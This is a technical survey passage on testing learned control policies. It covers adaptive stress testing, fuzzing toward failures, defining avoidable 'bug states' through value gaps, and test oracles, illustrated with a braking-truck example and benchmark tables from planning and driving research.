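Training an adversary can help when developers change the system and want to test it again. A recorded list of throttle values may no longer cause a failure, but an adversary that reacts to the system can adjust. Qin and colleagues tested this in a chase on a grid. They trained the adversary on a 4 × 4 grid, where it caught its target from 68% of starting positions. On a 10 × 10 grid, it succeeded from 9%, compared with 0.3% for an adversary with a randomly chosen policy. A tester who relied on the old adversary would still have missed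 most of the failures that a newly trained one might find.

### Adaptive stress testing

So far a permitted behaviour counts the same whether it happens daily or once in a century. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions, looks for the likeliest path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

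maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) over a₀, …, aₜ, subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where E is the set of failed states, each s is a state of the simulation, and each a is an action of the environment, such as a pedestrian's step or a sensor error.

The truck starts at position 8 with speed 1, and its brakes fail one time in ten. If the policy waits until cell 10 to brake, a single brake failure takes the truck past the limit, so this happens with probability 0.1. If the policy brakes immediately, the truck goes past the limit only after three failures in a row, which has probability 0.001. Both failing runs have a robustness of −1 when they enter cell 11, so robustness doesn't show that the second policy is a hundred times less likely to fail this way.

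Reinforcement learning can do the search, but it adds rewards, whereas the probabilities of successive events multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the environment's reward can be the logarithm of each action's probability, plus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. With base-10 logarithms, the first failing run in the example scores −1 and the second −3. The simulator has to report how likely each action was and whether a failure has occurred, but the tester doesn't need to know how the tested system works internally.

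*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars and compared two ways of searching: Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences through repeated simulation, and deep reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning was more efficient and found failures that were more likely to occur. Lee describes a variant that compares two systems by searching for events that make one fail but not the other. Developers can use it to check whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

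If the adversary is rewarded for likely actions, it may also learn to take only those actions and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Testers often prevent this by adding a reward for getting closer to a failure, for example by reducing the distance between the car and a pedestrian, but a suitable measure of closeness isn't always available. Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further, found failures in a pedestrian-crossing simulation without this extra reward. Other reinforcement-learning methods did not find failures in the same scenarios.

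The answer also depends on the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator underestimates how often pedestrians turn back, the search will favour some other accident. The probability of the likeliest failing run also does not measure the total risk. A thousand different failing runs, each with a probability of one in a million, are together ten times as likely as one run with a probability of one in ten thousand.

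### Fuzzing with an estimated distance to failure

Fuzzing, a term from software testing, means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to provoke errors. The algorithm that Jain and colleagues designed for learned policies works in non-deterministic environments. The policy chooses every action as usual, and the fuzzer chooses the outcomes:

1. Draw one of the possible starting states at random.
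2. List the states that the policy could reach in one step. If there are none, give up on this attempt.
3. If one of them is a failed state, stop and return the run that leads to it.
4. Otherwise estimate how far each state is from a failure. If exactly one state has the lowest estimate, stop looking ahead. If several are tied, look one step further and repeat the checks, up to a chosen depth.
5. Continue the run to one of the listed states, then return to step 2.

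Step 5 has two versions. The greedy version picks a state in the last layer with the lowest estimated distance to failure. The sampling version picks from all states seen during the lookahead, choosing state s with probability proportional to e^(−h(s)), where h(s) is its estimated distance to failure. A state whose estimate is one unit lower is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

The fuzzer computes the estimate from the failure formula. For a linear condition such as "position ≥ 11", the estimate is how far the state is from meeting the condition, or 0 if the condition is true. For "and", the fuzzer adds the estimates of the parts, and for "or", it takes the smallest.

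For example, a truck might be at cell 5 with speed 2 and have a policy that brakes at every step. If the brakes work, the truck moves to cell 6, five cells from a failure. If they don't, it moves to cell 7, four cells away, so the greedy fuzzer chooses this outcome. At the next step the fuzzer chooses cell 9 over cell 8, and a third brake failure then takes the truck to cell 11, where the run fails. The greedy fuzzer finds this failing run every time. A fuzzer that picked each outcome with equal probability would find a failing run in 15 of 64 attempts on average, or 23%.

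Jain and colleagues ran each of five configurations 1,000 times on every benchmark task. Three used one-step lookahead and chose outcomes uniformly, greedily or by weighted sampling. The other two used unlimited lookahead, one with greedy selection and one with sampling. In most domains with random outcomes, including a sliding-tile puzzle, an aircraft-unloading task and the truck problems, the distance estimates clearly increased the number of failing runs. Unlimited lookahead had the greatest effect but was by far the slowest. The choice between greedy and weighted selection mattered mainly when the lookahead was short.

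No configuration found a failing run in blocksworld, a block-stacking task, but this doesn't show that the blocksworld policies were safe. The researchers deliberately selected unsafe policies for the control and truck tasks, while the blocksworld policies came from earlier work. All configurations behaved identically on four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. These environments are deterministic, so there were no outcomes to choose between and only the random starting state varied.

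The algorithm must also be able to list every possible outcome of an action, which requires more than a simulator. And the estimate can be misleading. For example, with the condition "position ≥ 11", a truck at rest in cell 9 counts as closer to failure than one in cell 7 at speed 3.

### Random walks to new starting states

In a deterministic environment, the tester can only vary where the policy starts. Steinmetz and colleagues generate starting states by random walks. Their fuzzer keeps a pool of states, which at first contains only the task's initial state. It picks a state from the pool, takes up to five actions that the policy might not choose, and adds the resulting state to the pool. Every state in the pool is reachable from the initial state, so the method avoids testing the policy in situations that could never arise.

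An optional bias directs the walks towards states where the policy does poorly. Before each step, the fuzzer runs the policy from every possible next state. The longer the policy takes to reach its goal from a state, the more likely the walk is to move to that state. If the policy doesn't reach the goal, the walk can still move to that state, which goes into the pool, but the walk ends there. This prevents the pool from filling up with neighbouring versions of the same failure.

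They tested the bias on ASNets, neural networks that learn to solve planning tasks. The table shows the percentage of states in the pool from which the policy failed to reach a goal that was reachable:

| Domain | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.5 | 64.4 |
| Satellite | 16.9 | 85.7 |
| Transport | 17.7 | 50.9 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Spanner | 0 | 0 |

The drawback is computing time, since these networks took at least 0.2 seconds per decision and a run often had hundreds of steps. The biased search took longer to find its first failures but usually overtook the unbiased search later.

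A second option, the novelty filter, accepts a state only if it contains a pair of variable values that no state in the pool has. For example, the first state with package A in the van and the van at the depot would pass. The filter hardly changed the share of failures, but it spread them more widely. The average number of separate regions of failing states rose from 1.1 to 5.7 in Transport and from 1.1 to 7.1 in Storage, a warehouse domain.

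A run may be long only because the goal is far away, so *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) uses biases based on the shape of the run. The "loopiness" bias detects pairs of states that are far apart along the run but have a short path from the later state back to the earlier one, a sign that the policy is nearly going in circles. The "detour" bias compares the cost of each stretch with the estimated cost of the cheapest route between its ends. The "surface" bias detects stretches where the policy keeps acting without getting closer to the goal.

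At least one of the new biases beat both the older bias and unbiased walks in 8 of 12 domains for ASNets and in 4 of 6 for another type of network. The gains over the older bias were often small. In a task based on unloading Airbus transport aircraft, the share of states confirmed as bugs rose from 36% without a bias to 42% with the older bias and 52% with the detour bias. In Floortile, however, the share fell from 11% without a bias to about 5% or less with any of the biases.

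Eisenhut and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that further biases would help much. They ran versions with exact distances instead of estimates on tasks small enough to allow it. In theory, the exact detour and surface measures reveal whether a state is a bug, but using them generally did not make the search much better.

### Hard tasks and different failures

Many tools for testing learned policies use low reward as a sign of trouble. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) explain in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* why this doesn't work for well-trained policies. In the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which ones nearly failed. A robustness score based on the pole's angle could tell these runs apart, but someone would have to write the formula first.

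Prior Random Testing starts with situations that look difficult from the description of the task, such as a high initial speed for the cart or more traffic for a self-driving car. Because a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, the method also spreads the tests out by choosing the point farthest from those already tried. If a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next point is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest tried point, and the one after that is 0.5, which is 0.2 away. This rule tends to pick the ends of the range early, so the tester rescales the setting to put the hardest values there. Finding the farthest point is computationally hard with many settings, so the method fixes one setting at a time, beginning with the one with the largest gap.

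In their experiments, finding the first failure this way took less than half the effort of random testing. The drawback is that a very hard situation is also more likely to be one that no policy could handle.

Finding many failures is of limited use if they are all alike. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) groups failing runs by the similarity of their trajectories. It measures how many groups a search has reached and how evenly the failures are spread among them, and its evolutionary search treats diversity as a goal in itself. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses quality-diversity optimisation, a type of evolutionary search that returns a collection of good solutions that behave differently instead of a single best one. In three environments, this method made the failures more diverse without significantly reducing their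 number.

*DreamTest* (2026) addresses this concern while searching in an approximation. It uses a learned model of the environment to guide the search, then checks a limited number of the proposed tests in the real simulator. The evaluation excludes exact repeats of known failures and also counts groups of similar runs, since a slightly altered test can reproduce the same failure. However, these counts depend on how the tester defines similarity, because one bad decision can cause crashes that look quite different, and unrelated mistakes can cause similar ones.

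## When a failure counts against the policy

A search can return hundreds of failing runs, and some of them may start in situations that no policy could have escaped. To separate these from the failures that count against the policy, Steinmetz and colleagues compare the policy with the best possible alternative. The tester first chooses a testing objective, a function V that gives each policy a value in each state. V^π(s) is the value that the tested policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) is the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug state if

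|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

This difference is the testing-objective gap.

For a failure formula, the value is 1 if the policy's run avoids the failure and 0 if it doesn't. A bug state is a state s where V^π(s) = 0 and V*(s) = 1, meaning that the tested policy fails but some other policy would not. Steinmetz and colleagues write that earlier testing work checked only whether the policy fails, which in their view makes sense only if failures are avoidable by design.

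Earlier work on driving by Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, had already looked for simulated accidents that the tested car could have avoided in at least one way. The 2022 definition is more general because it also covers travel costs, the probability of reaching a goal, and any other objective that a tester can write as a value function.

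### The truck's verdicts

Suppose that the brakes are reliable. A truck that brakes at every step from position p and speed v covers v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on until it stops. That makes v(v − 1)/2 cells in total, and no other policy stops it sooner. A state is therefore safe exactly when

p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 10.

At position 4 and speed 3, written (4, 3), the sum is 7, so the state is safe. The tested policy holds its speed until cell 10 and stops in cell 13, so (4, 3) is a bug state. At (8, 3) the sum is 11. Every policy fails from there, including the tested one, so (8, 3) is not a bug state.

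The truck has not failed yet at (8, 3), because it is still two cells short of the limit. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) illustrates the same distinction with a car that is going too fast to brake in time and one that has crashed. Both cars are in unsafe states, but only the crashed car is in a failed state.

The tested policy fails from 22 of the 44 starting states. Four of these, (10, 2), (8, 3), (9, 3) and (10, 3), are unsafe. The other 18 are bug states.

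These verdicts change if the testing objective is robustness. From (8, 3), the tested policy runs on to cell 14 and scores −4, while full braking would stop the truck in cell 11 and score −1. The gap is 3, so (8, 3) becomes a bug state. The table gives the tested policy's value first and the best possible value second:

| State | Failure formula | Bug state? | Robustness | Bug state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
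| (4, 3) | 0, 1 | yes | −3, 3 | yes |
| (8, 1) | 1, 1 | no | 0, 2 | yes |
| (8, 3) | 0, 0 | no | −4, −1 | yes |

A tester who cares how hard the truck hits whatever is behind cell 10 has a reason to count (8, 3) as a bug state. But under the robustness objective, (8, 1) is also a bug state because the truck, although it stops in time, could have stopped two cells earlier. In all, 30 of the 44 starting states are bug states under this objective. The only policy with no bug states would brake whenever the truck moved and never set off from rest, so it would never deliver anything.

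The choice of objective had a similarly large effect when Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural networks in Gripper, a planning task in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The networks reached the goal from every state in the test pool, so none was a bug state under the objective of reaching the goal wherever possible. With cost as the objective, the researchers confirmed about 90% of the same states as bug states, because cheaper plans existed. (Whether a tester should hold a policy to an objective other than the one it learned from is a separate matter.)

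Robustness and cost also measure the size of a shortfall. The robustness gap is 6 at (4, 3) and 3 at (8, 3), so developers can use it to decide which state to examine first. With a failure formula, every bug state has a gap of exactly 1, so the gap can't be used to rank them.

### Bug states with blameless actions

At (4, 3) the tested policy holds its speed, which is harmless because the truck moves to (7, 3), where the sum is exactly 10 and full braking would still stop it in cell 10. The mistake comes one step later, when the policy holds its speed again and the truck reaches (10, 3). But (4, 3) is still a bug state under the failure formula, because the tested policy fails from there and another policy would not.

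Jain and colleagues describe a car whose policy accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state of that run is also a bug state, including the one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. Calling a state a bug state therefore means only that an avoidable failure occurs somewhere in the run that follows. Finding the fault, which is the decision responsible for the failure, takes further work.

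Testers can miss a failing policy if they judge each action separately and report a state only when the action chosen there is not part of any optimal policy. Steinmetz and colleagues reject this approach with an example that has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal. In both ordinary states, action b leads to the goal and action a leads to the other ordinary state. The objective is to reach the goal in any number of steps. Taking a in s₁ is part of an optimal policy that then takes b in s₂, and taking a in s₂ is part of an optimal policy that then takes b in s₁. But a policy that takes a in both states moves back and forth forever without reaching the goal, and this test would report neither state.

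The truck that waits forever in cell 4 shows the same problem, because any one wait is harmless as long as the truck can still set off at the next step.

Comparing the values of neighbouring states doesn't reveal the problem either. Under the looping policy, each state must have the same value as the state that follows it. This holds whether s₁ and s₂ both have value 1 or both have value 0, and only the whole run shows that 0 is correct.

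Loops are harmless when the requirement is only to stay out of failed states. A vehicle that circles a car park forever without hitting anything meets that requirement, and Jain and colleagues count such behaviour as safe.

### Hindsight and foresight

With reliable brakes, the truck's actions determine everything that happens to it. If the environment also affects the outcome, "another policy would have avoided this" can mean that the other policy would have avoided this particular crash, or that it would avoid a crash whatever the environment did. Suppose the truck must choose between two lanes, and a barrier then comes down across one of them, too late for the truck to stop. If the truck hits the barrier in the left lane, the crash was avoidable in hindsight, because the right lane was clear. But a policy that chose the right lane would crash whenever the barrier came down there, so no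 policy can avoid all of these crashes without knowing the future.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines both meanings in temporal logic on finite runs. Its example is a robot that looks after a plant. Suppose the plant needs water exactly once, the robot waters it in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot is responsible in hindsight, because the plant would have received the right amount if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing would have failed on a dry day, so the robot has an excuse.

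A failure is inexcusable if some policy would have avoided it and dominates the policy that failed. One policy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does. In the barrier example, neither choice of lane dominates the other, so the crash is excusable.

Driving researchers often use the hindsight meaning, since it turns the question into a search for one collision-free path. Ghodsi and colleagues fixed the movements of the other cars, listed the positions the tested car could reach at each step within its steering and acceleration limits, and discarded those that were off the road or occupied. Cars that deliberately attacked the tested car caused 208 accidents in 630 simulations, and the researchers estimate that an ideal driver could have avoided more than 90% of such accidents by acting about two seconds before the collision. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone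 Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) first optimise the traffic to cause a collision and then run a second optimisation to find a path that avoids it. If they find no such path, they don't use the scenario to improve the driving system.

These searches are given the future position of every other car. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) explains that a planner given all the random outcomes in advance can do at least as well as any policy that receives them only as they happen, so its result is an upper bound on what such a policy can achieve. If a barrier blocks one of two lanes with equal probability, the planner always gets through, while no real policy does so more than half the time. If even the planner would have crashed, no policy could have avoided the crash in the same traffic, so the failure does not count against the policy.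 But an escape route found in hindsight does not show that the policy made a mistake.

Even a finding that the tested car could not have avoided a collision assumes that the other cars would have kept to their recorded paths. If the tested car had braked earlier, the driver behind might have braked too, and a collision that looks unavoidable might not have happened. A collision that looks avoidable might also have happened anyway, because an attacking car could have followed the tested car into the lane that looked free. Ghodsi and colleagues also built a version in which the other cars react to each alternative path, but it was slow and needed too much memory.

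A recording does not show how the environment would have responded to a different action. If a truck rolled past cell 10 without using its brakes, the recording is consistent with both working and broken brakes. De Giacomo and colleagues assign responsibility if at least one environment consistent with the recording would justify it, so the truck's policy is responsible even if its brakes were actually broken. A tester with a simulator can instead go back and try the brakes.

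Some testers use a quick rule instead of a search to decide whether a collision was avoidable. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before it, the car had at least five metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They compute the stopping distance as v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, which is about 32 metres at 20 metres per second. On average, 60% of the collisions their tool produced were avoidable by this rule, with about 40% in one set-up and 80% in the other. The rule also counts a collision as avoidable when another vehicle rams the car from behind, if the road ahead was clear. Ghazal and colleagues treat the result as weak evidence and not as a substitute for calculating which states the car could have reached.

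Excusing each policy separately can also hide a joint failure. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022) gives the example of two programs that must each eventually send a message, but each waits for the other to go first. If one never sends its message, the joint requirement fails whatever the other does, so neither is individually to blame. They wait forever, although they could have met the requirement. Two robots could get stuck at a doorway in the same way, each waiting for the other to go through. This cannot happen with a pure safety property, for which two dominant policies always form a dominant pair.

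### What the rival policy can observe

The best possible value V*(s) also depends on the information available to the rival policy that sets this standard. Steinmetz and colleagues assume that a policy receives the state as its input. Many networks instead receive camera images or a few sensor readings, which can be identical in two different states.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows the consequence in a small grid world. A teacher knows which of two ends the goal is at, while a student sees only a short distance. Suppose the student starts in the middle, ten cells from each end, and can see two cells ahead. Its best plan is to pick a direction, walk eight cells, and turn round if the goal isn't there. If it picks the wrong direction, it takes 26 steps to reach the goal, while the teacher needs 10. If the objective is to minimise steps and the teacher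 sets the standard, the student's starting state is a bug state with a gap of 16. But no policy that sees only two cells ahead could guarantee reaching the goal in 10 steps whichever end it is at.

Training the student to copy this teacher doesn't close the gap. The student learns only that the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so it moves left and right at random until it can see one of the ends. *RAIL* (2026) states that, in general, a student that receives the same observation in two states must choose its actions with the same probabilities in both. This limit applies to the two trucks that differ only in whether a warning light was recently on, if the policy has no record of the light.

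A rival with full observation is still useful, for the same reason as a planner that knows the future. *DESPOT* (2016), a planning method for partly hidden states, uses the value achievable with full observation as an upper bound on the value achievable without it. If the rival also fails, the tested policy couldn't have succeeded. If only the rival succeeds, the evidence suggests a missing sensor or missing memory. This may well be a defect of the vehicle, but retraining the network on the same inputs won't fix it.

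Testers sometimes add a condition about what the car had detected. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) uses a threshold for how long the car had detected the other vehicle to decide whether a collision was avoidable. The study left out 141 of its 3,730 simulation runs because they contained unavoidable collisions. Such a threshold is fair for testing the part of the system that plans the car's path, but it is too lenient for testing the whole system if a better detector could have found the vehicle in the same images. A test of the whole system should give the rival the same raw sensor data that the car received.

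### Brakes that can fail

In the worst-case setting of Jain and colleagues, a state is safe only if some policy avoids failure under every possible outcome. If the brakes may fail every time they are applied, every state with a moving truck is unsafe. No policy can do better than the tested one from those states, so nothing counts as a bug, and a policy that accelerates towards cell 10 is treated the same as one that brakes all the way. For a truck at rest, the standard is far too strict, because staying put is safe and any policy that sets off has therefore made an avoidable mistake.

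Cascioli and colleagues say the main limiting assumption of their approach is that a safe policy exists, which is true in 12 of their 13 benchmark domains. Where this assumption fails, they suggest requiring safety wherever it is possible. Their example is that nobody can guarantee safe driving on icy roads, but a car should still not run red lights. This requires a separate failure formula for red lights. If a single formula covers both crashes and red lights, and a crash is always possible on ice, then every state is unsafe and running a red light no longer counts as a bug.

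One remedy is to assume a limit on what can go wrong. If the brakes fail at most once, the worst time is the first step, when the truck is fastest, and the failure carries it v extra cells. A state is then safe if p + v(v − 1)/2 + v ≤ 10. The sum at (4, 3) is exactly 10, so (4, 3) is a bug state again. If the brakes can fail twice, the sum is 13 and a failure from that state doesn't count against the policy. The tester therefore has to justify the assumed number of brake failures.

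Another remedy is to compare policies even where none can guarantee success. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) gives the example of a coffee machine that must make coffee whenever someone presses the button. No machine can guarantee this, because users may refuse to refill the water. "Good-enough" synthesis, a method for constructing controllers, requires success only for sequences of user behaviour that make success possible. Finkbeiner and Passing define dominance similarly. They compare two policies on the same sequence of inputs, and a dominant policy may fail only where every other policy would also have failed.

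For the truck, the inputs can be a list of the steps at which the brakes work. From (8, 1), the tested policy fails whenever the brakes don't work at the third step, while constant braking fails only if they work at none of the first three steps. Constant braking therefore succeeds on every list where the tested policy does, and on others too, which counts against the tested policy.

A dominant policy doesn't always exist, and the barrier example has none, so *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) uses a weaker standard. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Both lane choices meet this standard. Best-effort policies always exist, and *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that when any policy can guarantee success, the best-effort policies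 are exactly the ones that do.

The best-effort standard can be very lenient. In the version that De Giacomo and colleagues use, the environment may react to what the policy does, so the brakes could always fail for a truck that brakes early but work for one that has first held its speed for two steps. With such brakes, the tested policy succeeds from (8, 1) and constant braking fails, so constant braking no longer dominates the tested policy. No other policy does either, so the tested policy counts as best-effort from (8, 1). It is still not best-effort from (4, 3), where it fails whatever the brakes do and braking at once could succeed. An environment that reacts is a reasonable model of other drivers, but a fixed list of failures seems more realistic for mechanical faults.

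### Probabilities of failure

If the tester knows how often the brakes fail, the testing objective can be the probability of avoiding failure. Suppose they fail one time in ten. If the truck holds its speed at (4, 3), it reaches (7, 3), where it must brake successfully three times in a row to stop in time. The probability of that is 0.9³ = 0.729, so no policy can do better after holding once.

If the truck brakes at (4, 3) instead, the brakes work with probability 0.9 and take it to (6, 2), from where constant braking succeeds with probability 0.989. With probability 0.1 they fail, and the truck is at (7, 3) after all. Braking at once therefore gives

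0.9 × 0.989 + 0.1 × 0.729 ≈ 0.963.

At (4, 3), the tested policy holds twice and has no chance of satisfying the specification, so its gap is 0.963. A policy that held once and then braked would have a gap of 0.234 there. At (8, 3), even the best policy has no chance, so the gap is 0.

Unlike the worst-case test, this objective separates reckless policies from careful ones even where neither can guarantee success. Its drawback is that any shortfall, however small, creates a bug state. For example, constant braking from (7, 1) succeeds with probability 0.9999, but rolling forward one cell before braking succeeds with probability 0.999, so (7, 1) is a bug state for a policy that does the latter.

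A limit on the acceptable probability of failure removes such trivial cases. Steinmetz and colleagues note that their definition covers objectives of this type. The value is 1 if the policy stays within the limit and 0 if it doesn't. From (4, 3), the lowest achievable probability of failure is 0.037, and a policy that holds once and then brakes fails with probability 0.271. Its verdict depends on the limit:

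| Highest acceptable probability of failure | Can any policy meet it from (4, 3)? | Does holding once, then braking, meet it? | Bug state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no | no | no |
| 0.05 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.30 | yes | yes | no |

Under the strictest limit, as under the worst-case standard, a failure doesn't count against the policy, because no policy can meet that limit. Cascioli and colleagues describe how their method could use such limits. A fault would then be a decision that makes it impossible for any policy to stay within the limit. They leave the analysis of these faults to future work.

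With random outcomes, one failing run also no longer shows that the policy's value is below the best possible. Even the best policy fails from (4, 3) in about 37 of 1,000 runs. The tester has to estimate the policy's value from repeated runs, and a smaller gap between that value and the best possible takes more runs to detect. A few dozen runs will usually distinguish success rates of 0.963 and 0.729. Rates of 0.9999 and 0.999 take many more, because even in 10,000 runs the tester should expect only about one failure at the first rate and ten at the second.

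## Proving a failure avoidable by finding a safe alternative

A failing run gives the tested policy's value in a state, but to confirm a bug, the tester also has to show that another policy would do better there. Testers call a procedure that shows this a test oracle, even if it confirms only some of the bug states. The most direct kind searches for a better policy, which requires a model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of every action.

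### As hard as planning

If a delivery van's policy is to wait in the depot forever, its starting state is a bug state exactly when some other policy could deliver the packages. A method that can always decide whether a state is a bug state can therefore also decide whether a planning problem has a solution, which is why Steinmetz and colleagues say that confirming bugs includes planning as a special case.

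Deciding whether a plan exists in a deterministic environment is PSPACE-complete, according to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024). This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the task description. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) classifies the problem with non-deterministic actions as EXP-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the description. If the policy also can't observe the full state, the problem is 2-EXP-complete, which is harder still. A temporal-logic goal doesn't necessarily make the problem harder. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) finds the same two classes, PSPACE and EXP, for goals in a logic whose operators refer to the run so far.

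Using a planner to find a safe alternative is difficult because people mostly train policies for tasks on which planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore accept oracles that miss some bugs. In safety testing, planning may still be practical, because avoiding failed states can be much easier than the task the policy learned.

### What bounds can prove

Planning researchers have many fast methods for bounding the best possible value V*(s) without computing it. Suppose the objective is to minimise cost. An optimistic bound h(s) is never above the best cost, and a pessimistic bound H(s) is never below it:

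h(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ H(s).

If the tested policy needs 20 hours for a delivery and an optimistic bound says that no policy can do it in less than 9, it is tempting to conclude that the policy wastes time. But the best possible time could still be 20 hours. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that such bounds confirm a bug only if

H(s) < V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is again the value of the tested policy. The proof is short. If the inequality is true, then V*(s) ≤ H(s) < V^π(s), so s is a bug state with a gap of at least V^π(s) − H(s). If it is false, then h(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V^π(s) ≤ H(s). The policy's own cost now lies between the two bounds, so nothing rules out that it is the best possible cost.

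A pessimistic bound normally comes from an actual plan that a faster, imperfect planner has found. To prove that a failure was avoidable, the tester therefore has to find a better solution than the policy's, and the optimistic bound does not help with this.

Steinmetz and colleagues hoped to get around this by comparing s with a second state s₀, for example the state from which a random walk reached s. Suppose the policy's cost rises from 10 in s₀ to 20 in s, while the best cost lies between 8 and 10 in s₀ and between 9 and 15 in s. The best cost can have risen by at most 7, so the gap between the policy's cost and the best cost must have grown, and s is a bug state. However, the upper bound of 15 already shows this without the comparison, because it is below the policy's cost of 20. If that bound had been 20, the best cost could have risen by as much as 12, and the comparison would not have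 shown that s is a bug state.

To show that the gap is larger in s than in s₀, the tester must always show at least that the gap in s is above zero. If H(s) is no better than the policy's cost, the gap in s could still be zero, whatever the bounds in s₀ are.

For a failure formula, avoiding the failure has the value 1, so a pessimistic bound of 1 proves that some policy avoids it. If the optimistic bound is 0, no policy could have avoided the failure, and the tester can discard the state. Optimistic bounds can also shorten the search for a lower-cost plan, because the search can abandon any partial plan that cannot end up below the policy's cost.

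### Early oracles for goals and costs

Steinmetz and colleagues built several oracles on this basis for deterministic tasks. Aras, an existing tool, takes the plan that the policy produced and tries to lower its total action cost. The lookahead oracle tries all sequences of up to two actions from the tested state s, then runs the policy from each resulting state. If the policy fails from s but succeeds after one of these sequences, s is a bug state. Steinmetz and colleagues stopped at two actions because their networks were slow to run.

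Other oracles rely on the fact that every action can be undone in some tasks. The goal is then reachable from every test state, so every failure to reach it is a bug and no search is necessary. These oracles can also show that the policy's cost is higher than necessary, by retracing the random walk. Suppose a walk of cost 3 leads from a state where the policy needs 10 to reach the goal to one where it needs 20. Retracing the walk and then running the policy from the first state costs 13 instead of 20, so the second state is a bug state.

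The table shows the percentage of test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs. The missed-goal columns cover states from which the policy did not reach the goal, and the excess-cost columns cover states from which it did.

| Domain | Missed goal: lookahead | Missed goal: perfect oracle | Excess cost: lookahead | Excess cost: Aras | Excess cost: going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 97.8 | 100 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 1.5 |
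| Storage | 88.5 | 100 | 13.9 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Satellite | 88.2 | 100 | 70.5 | 37.4 | 1.0 |
| Blocksworld | 65.3 | 100 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7 | 100 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| VisitAll | 19.8 | 100 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Floortile | 0.7 | 4.6 | 33.7 | 49.0 | – |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 60.0 | – |
| Gripper | no failures | no failures | 15.2 | 90.1 | 0.5 |

The figures for missed goals in Floortile and Matching Blocksworld are low mostly because nearly all of the failures there began in states from which no policy could reach the goal. Nobody knows how many cost bugs the oracles missed, because a perfect oracle would have to plan optimally, which was infeasible on most of these tasks.

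Later oracles reuse more information. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, compared related states with each other and got the best results by combining this with search. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, added a source of alternatives that training already produces, the intermediate versions of the policy. An older version does better than the final one in some states. Sievers and colleagues kept 20 older versions and ran up to five of them on each test state.

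An older version of the policy can help even if it never reaches the goal. Suppose the tested policy goes from s to a later state t at a cost of 12, then from t to the goal at a cost of 8. If an older version reaches t at a cost of 5 and then drives in circles, following it to t and the tested policy from there gives a plan with a total cost of 13 instead of 20.

In Blocksworld, the earlier oracles and the new one, which uses older versions of the policy, together confirmed that 75% of the states from which the policy failed to reach its goal were bugs. The best earlier oracle alone confirmed 48.1% and the older versions alone 35.4%, so the two methods found largely different bugs. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the older versions added nothing to the 73.2% that the earlier oracle confirmed. The policies and test states differ from those of 2022, so these percentages don't measure progress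 since then. Every Blocksworld action can be undone, so all of the failures there were bugs, and even the best combination left a quarter of them unconfirmed.

### An update rule for safe states

When the failure formula describes failed states to avoid, the alternative policy only has to stay out of them. A truck that parks forever is good enough, even though it delivers nothing. Jain and colleagues suggest that this makes finding a safe alternative easier in practice than the problem the policy under test learned to solve, although deciding safety remains hard in general. For formulas that depend on earlier events, the search has to run on the product of the environment and the monitor.

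They define the value of a state so that 1 is bad, the reverse of the value for failure formulas used so far. A failed state has the value 1, and a state is safe if its best possible value is 0. For every state that has not failed, the values follow from the update

V(s) ← min over actions a of ( max over possible outcomes s′ of a: V(s′) ).

The maximum picks the worst outcome of an action, and the minimum picks the action whose worst outcome is best.

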